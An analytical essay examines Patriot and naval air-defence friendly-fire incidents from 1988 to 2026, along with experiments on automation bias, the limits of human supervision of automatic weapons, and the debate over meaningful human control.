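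Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The RAF board put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the computer's classification to the Tornado's destruction. The sources may be measuring different intervals, since the longest figure includes the interceptor's flight. The board's figure deserves the most weight because the board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. A minute is fairly long in air defence, so lack of time does not by itself explain the mistake.

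The board found several other causes. The classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on the basis of that classification. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

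IFF failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted mode, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure would probably have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 too.

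The battery also had limited information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for its return, but a route that allowed for the Patriot positions might have kept it away from the battery.

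### The American F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, according to a statement by Central Command, the US headquarters that ran the war, in Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*.

In this case the aircraft fired the mistaken shot. According to the Defense Science Board, the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile site. The board's public summary does not report how Patriot classified the F-16 or how long the pilot had to decide. It does describe air defence systems that shared too little information, which left batteries "very much alone".

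Pilots were already nervous about Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Lambeth on allied aircrews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and made frantic radio calls to get Patriot radars to break their lock. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the battery's crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising the battery, but the Defense Science Board's summary does not mention this, and the claim is too weakly supported to rely on.

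### The Navy F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when they passed near Karbala in central Iraq. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), by Thomas Ricks in The Washington Post, reports the chain of errors that Central Command later described. One Patriot battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident in the identification. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

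Hawley, who studied both shootdowns for the Army, gives a different account of the final order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let them stay in automatic mode without firing and gave people a second look before any launch. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

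Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot unit in the same battalion, gives a similar account in *Blue On Blue*. Unnamed sources told Riggs that the battery's screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

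The missile may never have existed. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, and Ding explains that Patriot radars close together could produce false ballistic tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If interference caused the track, it could have misled both batteries, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of a missile. Hawley believes the crew fired at this false track. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no missile there and homed in on White's jet.

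The Army had evidence of the problem before the war. Riggs cites an internal Army report about a battery in Jordan that had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. According to the report, sharing the experience with other units could have reduced the problem. Riggs's team had watched false tracks appear in Kuwait, and once an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into an operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot. Soldiers said they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18.

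### The inquiries

The official inquiry into the Tornado shootdown had better evidence than the one into White's. The RAF board could check witnesses' memories against the Tornado's recorder, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working in White's case. Central Command took 20 months to release its findings and published only a summary, which did not explain why operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, again without detail.

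The American and British findings on the Tornado agree on most of the facts but differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command blamed the aircraft's IFF and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the RAF findings to Parliament, listed the IFF failure alongside Patriot's wide criteria and weak rules of engagement. The British version is more useful for judging a weapon because transponders sometimes fail and a safe procedure has to allow for that.

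The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. Its task force received about 40 briefings between August 2003 and April 2004, including some from Army and Air Force investigators and from Raytheon. The full report is secret, but the public summary identifies three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. Air defence systems also shared too little information. The third shortfall was Patriot's operating procedure, which was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. The task force thought this procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

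The Army Research Laboratory asked how the Army had got into that position. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, wanted to know how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train and operate.

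The team traced the shootdowns to decisions taken years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to handle the rest, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had revealed misclassifications, but training did not cover them. Drills rewarded operators for following routine rather than using judgement, and the Army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The result was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, so he has a stake in the diagnosis but did not reach it with hindsight.

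### Eighteen per cent, or one in twenty thousand

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, so fratricide made up 18% of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties.

Both figures are correct. The first describes how often a shot was a mistake, and the second how often a friendly flight ended in one. They differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, by about 4,500 to one (the Defense Science Board says 4,000). Let F be the number of friendly flights, e the chance that Patriot fires at any one of them, and M the number of enemy missiles it engages. Then

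share of engagements that are fratricides = F × e / (F × e + M).

With 41,000 flights and an error rate of one in 20,500, F × e is 2. With nine missiles, the share is 2/11, or 18%. The next table changes only the number of missiles.

| Enemy missiles engaged | Allied aircraft hit | Fratricides as a share of engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% |
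| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The same weapon and crews could therefore look terrible or excellent depending on how many missiles the enemy fired. Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, 22 times lower than its actual rate, to bring the share down to 1% against nine missiles. An automatic mode designed for a mass attack has to be far more accurate to keep that share low when attacks are rare.

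Neither rate is a precise measure of Patriot's reliability. The 18% is based on only eleven engagements, and if they are treated as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, in which case the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500. But several batteries could track the same flight, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The error rate per observation was therefore lower than the rate per sortie.

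Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including the F-16 case, in which Patriot was the target. The 18% figure is the better measure of Patriot's mistakes because it leaves that case out.

The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Central Command told the Arms Control Association that Patriot did not engage six other missiles because of where they were going to land. Coalition commanders had feared chemical warheads, so they had good reason to want a defence that fired fast.

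### Trust, training or software

Hawley mainly blames excessive trust in the system. The Army was too impressed with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, and crews learned to follow the system. In his view they did what the Army had taught them, and he thought it unfair that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in White's case. Central Command decided against any discipline. What crews did once they became suspicious is good evidence for his view. On the same night, Riggs's sources say, the crew of a battery about 100 miles farther south saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change to a missile. They had orders to launch, but the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the crew that had shot down White saw 15 missiles on their screen at once and lost contact with their command centre. They had authority to shoot, but the officers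 held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

These reports need some caution. Riggs's sources also said that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, which contradicts the RAF board.

The Army's board of inquiry blamed training more directly. It called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and criticized rote drills. Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference, because identification problems left crews with little time or information to overrule the computer. The southern battery's experience supports both views, since its officers used good judgement but were also farther from the front and had more time to decide.

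Ding's explanation starts with how the Army bought the software. Patriot's developers followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers fix the requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence. By the time soldiers tried the software, it was too late or too expensive to change the basic design. More contact with crews could have shown the developers that Patriot needed criteria it could adapt to the missiles in a particular war. This is a good explanation of why known faults survived for years, but it explains less about the night Patriot shot down the Tornado, when the aircraft's transponder had failed and the battery's radios were still in transit. Ding also describes the faulty IFF as Raytheon's technology, whereas the Defense Science Board's summary describes a general failure of Mode 4 and does not blame the company.

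A fourth view is that such accidents are bound to happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow called them "normal accidents" and argued that in a complex system whose parts react quickly to one another, some combination of small failures will eventually get past every safeguard. Ding accepts that this fits White's case, in which radars interfered with each other unexpectedly, but points out that the risk to the Tornado was known in advance.

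These explanations mostly lead to different remedies. If crews trusted the machine too much, they need permission to doubt it and practice in doing so, but if the software was at fault, more training would mainly teach them to compensate for its errors. Software seems to best explain why the false classifications kept appearing, and trust and training why crews acted on them.

### What the Army and the RAF changed

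The fastest and harshest change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved each engagement. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did no harm. Similar limits were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

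The RAF recommended that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure, and that planners work more closely with the people running operations. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's engagements.

The Army revised Patriot's software, added a larger command post so that two soldiers in a van would no longer make the decision with so little outside information, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. A major test in 2006 could have shown whether the software fixes worked, but Hawley reports that the crews arrived without the skills they were supposed to have learned. Fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, so the result doesn't settle whether software or training was the bigger problem. By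 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, but it had not made training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### When the computer was right

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was there to investigate reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

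A person made this decision, with more time than either Patriot crew seems to have had and with correct data available. The official investigation emphasized human error and stress. Ding puts more weight on the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully years earlier for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Another possible cause is that the computer reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received information about the wrong plane.

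On 22 December 2024, the US Navy made a mistake closer to the Patriot cases. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second jet. The ship had identified the first as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a rapid series of missteps, along with rushed training and failed equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup on the cruiser", which suggests that people aboard did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Officials called the incident preventable despite the constant threat to the strike group from missiles and drones, according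 to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

### The Iran war of 2026

US Central Command (CENTCOM) has attributed one friendly-fire incident in the 2026 Iran war to air defences. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March, US Eastern time, during Iranian missile, drone and aircraft attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

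The downing of three U.S. F-15Es may not have involved a ground-based weapon. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, a claim Janes called uncorroborated. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* likewise reports that surface-based systems are no longer the main explanation. Until investigators identify the weapon, the case is poor evidence about automatic defences.

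In a second incident, on 4 December, an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz through "incorrect targeting", according to a preliminary military assessment reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). The pilot survived. Toropin (2026) adds in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon will now use "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for all such cases.

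### What the person at the console could do

A rule that a person must approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did approve that shot. Such a rule might have saved White if the battery had stayed in semi-automatic mode and someone had checked the track's speed before approving. A human decision and several minutes to make it did not prevent the shootdown of Flight 655. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its mode.

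But people did prevent some shootdowns. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, and Patriot fired on very few of them. Not every false track would have led to a launch, so the number of aircraft the crews saved is unknown. The crews known to have held fire had time to check other data, or a recent reason to distrust the screen. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, but they had little outside information and had been trained to trust the computer.

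These cases also make it harder to rely on supervision as a condition for an exception. Patriot operators could abort an interceptor in flight, so the system would probably meet, on paper, the supervision condition in the Pentagon's defensive exemption. A developer deciding whether to support such a weapon would learn more by asking what information the operator has that the computer lacks, and how many friendly aircraft will be in the area for each expected missile.

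Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against large numbers of ballistic missiles. In such an attack, operators who distrust the system and supervise it too closely could prevent it from firing in time.

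## What a human supervisor can do in seconds

A person who supervises a defensive weapon may have the job of approving each shot before the weapon fires, vetoing shots the weapon has chosen, or changing the weapon's mode, which includes switching it off. People who promise "human supervision" rarely specify which of these jobs they mean. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of "loop" terminology, observes that "human-on-the-loop" usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to.

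### Approving, vetoing and changing the mode

To approve a shot, an operator has to identify the object. Just reading the computer's label adds nothing to it, so the operator needs other evidence, such as the object's speed and height, an IFF reply, a list of expected flights or a radio call. That evidence has to arrive while an interceptor can still meet the target. The time budget worked out earlier for a ship left a person between zero and 64 seconds.

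A veto requires the same evidence and also a reason to look for it, because the operator has to notice one wrong label among several correct ones. If operators can abort an interceptor in flight, as Patriot's can, they have a few more seconds to do this. A ship gun doesn't give them that extra time. The extra seconds can seem more useful afterwards than they were. The Army board that examined the loss of Nathan White's F/A-18 decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, which Hawley calls an obvious case of hindsight bias.

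To change the mode, an operator needs to know how many missiles the enemy is likely to fire, how many friendly aircraft are flying, and whether the system has been producing false tracks, but doesn't need to know what any single object is. An emergency shutdown is harder, because the operator may have only seconds to recognise a fault, and shutting down also stops the weapon from firing at real missiles.

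| | Approve a shot | Veto a shot | Change the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | What this object is | Which label is wrong | Which threats and friendly aircraft to expect |
| Time available | Up to about a minute, sometimes none | Seconds | Minutes to hours, but seconds in an emergency |
| If the person does nothing | The weapon holds fire | The weapon fires | The weapon stays in its current mode |
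| Typical mistake | Approving without checking, or too late | Missing the wrong label | Keeping a mode that suited an earlier threat |

### Identifying an aircraft in seven seconds

The experiments most similar to approving a shot ask people to identify aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

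People with a moderate knowledge of AI switched answers most often after AI advice, about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The study counted every switch, including switches to the right answer, so these figures measure the AI's influence, not how often it misled people.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, and found that cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences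 such as age and practice scores. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, was thoroughly tested, which is the kind of information a good supervisor should respond to.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with any AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. A true rejection rate that high would be alarming in missile defence, where rejecting a correct warning lets a missile through.

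The cadets were volunteers in a classroom survey. Half the advice they received was wrong, a far higher error rate than any army would accept in a radar. They took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, so military training may not explain the whole difference. The design also could not test whether people notice a threat when the machine gives no warning.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) is much less reassuring. In its first experiment, 135 people watched images that each appeared for about two-thirds of a second, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A humanoid robot commented on each choice, but its opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed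 their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, not much better than guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce a military procedure, and the two tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly. One difference that matters for weapons is that the cadets could check the advice against a guide, while Holbrook's participants could deliberate for as long as they liked but had only an uncertain memory to go on. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but little outside information, so it was closer to Holbrook's participants in this respect.

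### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure seems to make people rely on automation, though it does not always make their decisions worse. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants had five minutes to match missiles to strike missions and could use an automated planner. In the harder version, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left.

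The odds of using the planner doubled under pressure, and overall scores did not fall significantly. Either the pressure was too mild to lower scores or the planner offset its effect. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Ninety seconds is a long time in air defence, so these results are weak evidence about a ten-second engagement.

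*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a different effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. Half of the images had a time limit. The advice improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases the experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the errors larger. The increase in error size has no direct equivalent in air defence, where a crew either fires at a friendly aircraft or does not.

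Evidence from serving military personnel is scarcer. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty aviators for the US Army. The aviators handled several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. They scored better when they used the automation more, and they followed its prompts more often when their workload was high. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. If that holds for missile crews, an army cannot identify the operators who rely on the machine too much by asking them how much they trust it.

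The effort of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. This is a reason to always show an object's speed next to its label, instead of behind a tab as on the Patriot screens that Riggs described.

Expertise probably reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks suited to their field, while many of the other nine used paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. This is encouraging for trained crews, but expertise helps less in an organisation that discourages doubt. Patriot's operators were also doing their own job in 2003,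 and the Army had taught them to trust the system.

### Long watches and lost skills

Participants in all of these experiments knew that a decision was coming, whereas an air defence crew may wait weeks for one. Cummings's laboratory at MIT simulated a shorter wait in an experiment described by MIT News. Participants supervised four simulated drones for four hours, labelled the targets the drones found as hostile or friendly, and ordered strikes on the hostile ones. The work required input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and cameras recorded when people turned away from the screen.

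Participants in the four-hour experiment spent almost half of the time distracted. The person with the highest score also paid the most attention, although distraction did not ruin everyone's performance. The experiment was much shorter than a deployment, and nobody's life depended on the result. Danger might keep a real crew more alert, but fatigue and repeated false alarms would make them less alert.

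Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automation to stay vigilant. Operators who rarely control an engagement themselves are slower to notice when something is wrong and to take over, and over months they lose basic skills. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which a crew must intervene are also the hardest to train for.

Automation bias may get worse as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A navy that improves its threat classifier should therefore expect crews to catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

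### Do training and explanations help?

The cadets' results suggest that education can help, but Kahn and colleagues did not test which part of it helped. Hawley advises more specifically that crews should learn that the system is fallible, practise on difficult cases, and build trust from experience of when it works. Routine drills can instead give crews unwarranted confidence. In Hawley's 2007 account, Patriot crews believed they were ready for combat because they were good at such drills. None of the experiments above compares air defence crews before and after better training, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

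Explanations from the machine may not reduce automation bias. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the designs that reduce it most make people check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An operator with ten seconds is likely to gain more from a plain reading of speed and height than from a written explanation.

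Good training also cannot fully make up for a bad display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. It recommends formal qualification standards to ensure users understand their systems.

Another option is to add a second automated aid. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a simulated air traffic control study, found that a simpler aid could help when a more advanced one failed, but that having both could be harmful if the simpler aid failed too. In a missile battery, a second classifier that uses the same radar data may well fail when the first does. In White's case, two batteries both indicated a missile that probably did not exist.

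### Four false alarms and nine missiles

The formula for the share of fratricides in 2003 also gives the share of false alarms, and can be extended to include a supervisor. For illustration, a computer that recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise 4.1 false alarms over the same 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy missiles. That is 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) = 31% of all alarms.

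The computer correctly identifies 99.99% of friendly flights, but nearly one in three of its alarms is false. If the weapon fires at every alarm, it fires at about four friendly aircraft.

If a supervisor catches half of the false alarms, the weapon fires at about two friendly aircraft, and their share of its shots falls from 31% to 19%. But checking also delays some shots at real missiles. If it delays one in five, and half of the delayed shots come too late, one real missile in ten gets through because of the supervision. The table changes only the number of missiles.

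| Real missiles | False share of alarms | Friendly aircraft spared | Missiles let through by delay | Aircraft spared per missile let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31% | 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4% | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 900 | 0.5% | 2 | 90 | 0.02 |

With nine missiles, the supervisor spares more than two aircraft for each missile let through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the missile would hit. Sparing two aircraft is worth letting a stray rocket land in the desert, but a warhead that lands on a crowded barracks may kill far more people than the aircraft carry. With 900 missiles, the same supervisor does much more harm than good under almost any assumption.

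Supervision helps only to the extent that the person can tell false alarms from real missiles. Someone who blocked half of all alarms at random would catch half of the false ones, but would also block half of the shots at real missiles. People's ability to tell the two apart changes with workload, so *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) estimates their rates of correct detections and false alarms separately for different workloads. An army that tested its crews only on quiet days could badly overestimate how many false alarms they would catch in a raid.

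By the same arithmetic, more accurate software might help less than engineers expect. If they halve the error rate to one sortie in 20,000, about two false alarms remain. If crews then relax and catch only a quarter of them instead of half, the weapon fires at about 1.5 friendly aircraft instead of 2. That improvement is half as large as it would be if the crews performed as well as before.

### Does a person on the loop make the weapon safe?

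Human supervisors do stop some of a defensive weapon's mistakes, as several Patriot crews did in 2003, and they do it best when they can check the machine's label against something else. But no experiment described here shows that a person can reliably catch more than half of the errors on a real air defence console. The evidence therefore doesn't support the common claim that a defensive weapon is safe because a person can stop it.

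The US Army relied on a similar claim for Patriot without testing it. According to Hawley's 2007 report, evaluators treated soldiers' performance as a secondary issue and measured it mostly with questionnaires. A more useful test would mix false alarms with real ones and record how often the crew stops each kind, which would give both rates needed for the calculation above.

The opposite claim is that the person is only there to take the blame, and Hawley's experience gives it some support. American air defence systems operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and Hawley believed officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the console. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, likewise warned that decision aids can raise ethical problems of accountability,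 which designers do not always recognise.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people experience such an arrangement. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. A simulated AI had already blocked some of the options, leaving six, four, two or one. People with one option chose better and faster, because the AI always left the right action available whenever a right action existed. But after a final crash that nobody could have prevented, they felt less responsible than people with two, four or six options, among whom the number of options made no significant difference.

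This experiment measured how responsible participants felt, not who deserved blame, and the participants were not trained overseers. Across all groups, they chose to reject every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection could not solve the drone's problem. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice and warn that it can turn an overseer into a scapegoat. A veto that expires before any independent evidence can arrive is a similar pseudo-choice. Two real options were enough to preserve a sense of responsibility, which suggests that designers can simplify an operator's choices a good deal without making them meaningless.

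The claim about blame is accurate for an operator who has three seconds and a single label on the screen, but not for the Patriot officers who examined the flight data and held fire, or for a commander who decides in the morning which mode the battery will use.

### Choosing the mode before the attack

The case for choosing modes in advance rests mostly on operational experience and base-rate reasoning about rare attacks, and none of these studies tested it in a controlled experiment. In 2003, Iraq was firing few missiles while thousands of friendly aircraft were flying. A commander who saw this could have moved the Patriot batteries to a more restrictive mode days before the third airman died, without having to judge any track in seconds.

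The Army later wrote part of this lesson into its manual. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews can choose either mode but typically use the automatic one.

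This rule sensibly reserves automatic fire for the threats that leave the least time, but it relies on the computer's label to determine which mode applies. In 2003 the computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and White's jet a ballistic missile, and the manual still permits automatic fire at both kinds of missile. The rule therefore mainly protects aircraft that the computer has recognised as aircraft. To protect the others, commanders would also have to restrict automatic fire when few missiles are likely and many friendly aircraft are in the area.

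The order that led to White's death shows that changing a battery's mode is safe only if everyone in the chain of command can see which mode each battery is in and what the next order will do.

Commanders can also decide beforehand how much risk to accept while waiting for better information. Brookings quotes Larry Lewis, who studied the Patriot incidents for the Center for Naval Analyses, on "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed platform can move closer to check whether a threat is real because only a machine would be lost if it were. This argument does not apply to a destroyer, where waiting could endanger hundreds of people.

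Setting the mode in advance depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. A battery that requires approval for every shot because attacks have been rare may still be in that mode when the first large salvo arrives. The doctrine statements in Aegis partly address this problem by letting a crew automate its response to only the most urgent threats, so that in a surprise attack the system can respond to those threats without waiting for a person.

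## Meaningful human control and the case of air defence

Many campaigners and governments want to judge autonomous weapons by whether people keep "meaningful human control", which means more than nominal control over the use of force. They disagree about when people must exercise that control. On a ship, people could do so in the seconds before a gun fires, or hours earlier, when a commander decides where and for how long the gun may run in automatic mode. Air defence weapons are hard to judge by this standard because most governments accept them, even though they often fire too fast for anyone to consider each target.

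### Where the term comes from

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate. The group set out the idea in *Killer Robots* (2013), a response to the British government's promise that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 thought the promise meant little. British military doctrine from 2011 had described an uncrewed aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, and called this entirely legal as long as the system assessed the legal principles properly.

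Article 36 asked for human control over each attack and set three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the likely effects and the reason the weapon has proposed a particular object. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

As the term spread, many people dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A Phalanx crew controls the weapon in that it can switch the gun on and off, but in automatic mode the computer performs the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets.

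Some campaigners have defined the weapons they oppose by the absence of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without it. Under that definition, deciding whether Phalanx is a fully autonomous weapon requires first deciding what its crew must do to be in control.

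### What each account says about a ship gun

The strictest account of meaningful human control, which Drone Wars UK quotes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, requires people to deliberate about a target "before initiating any and every attack". A gun in automatic mode does not meet this requirement.

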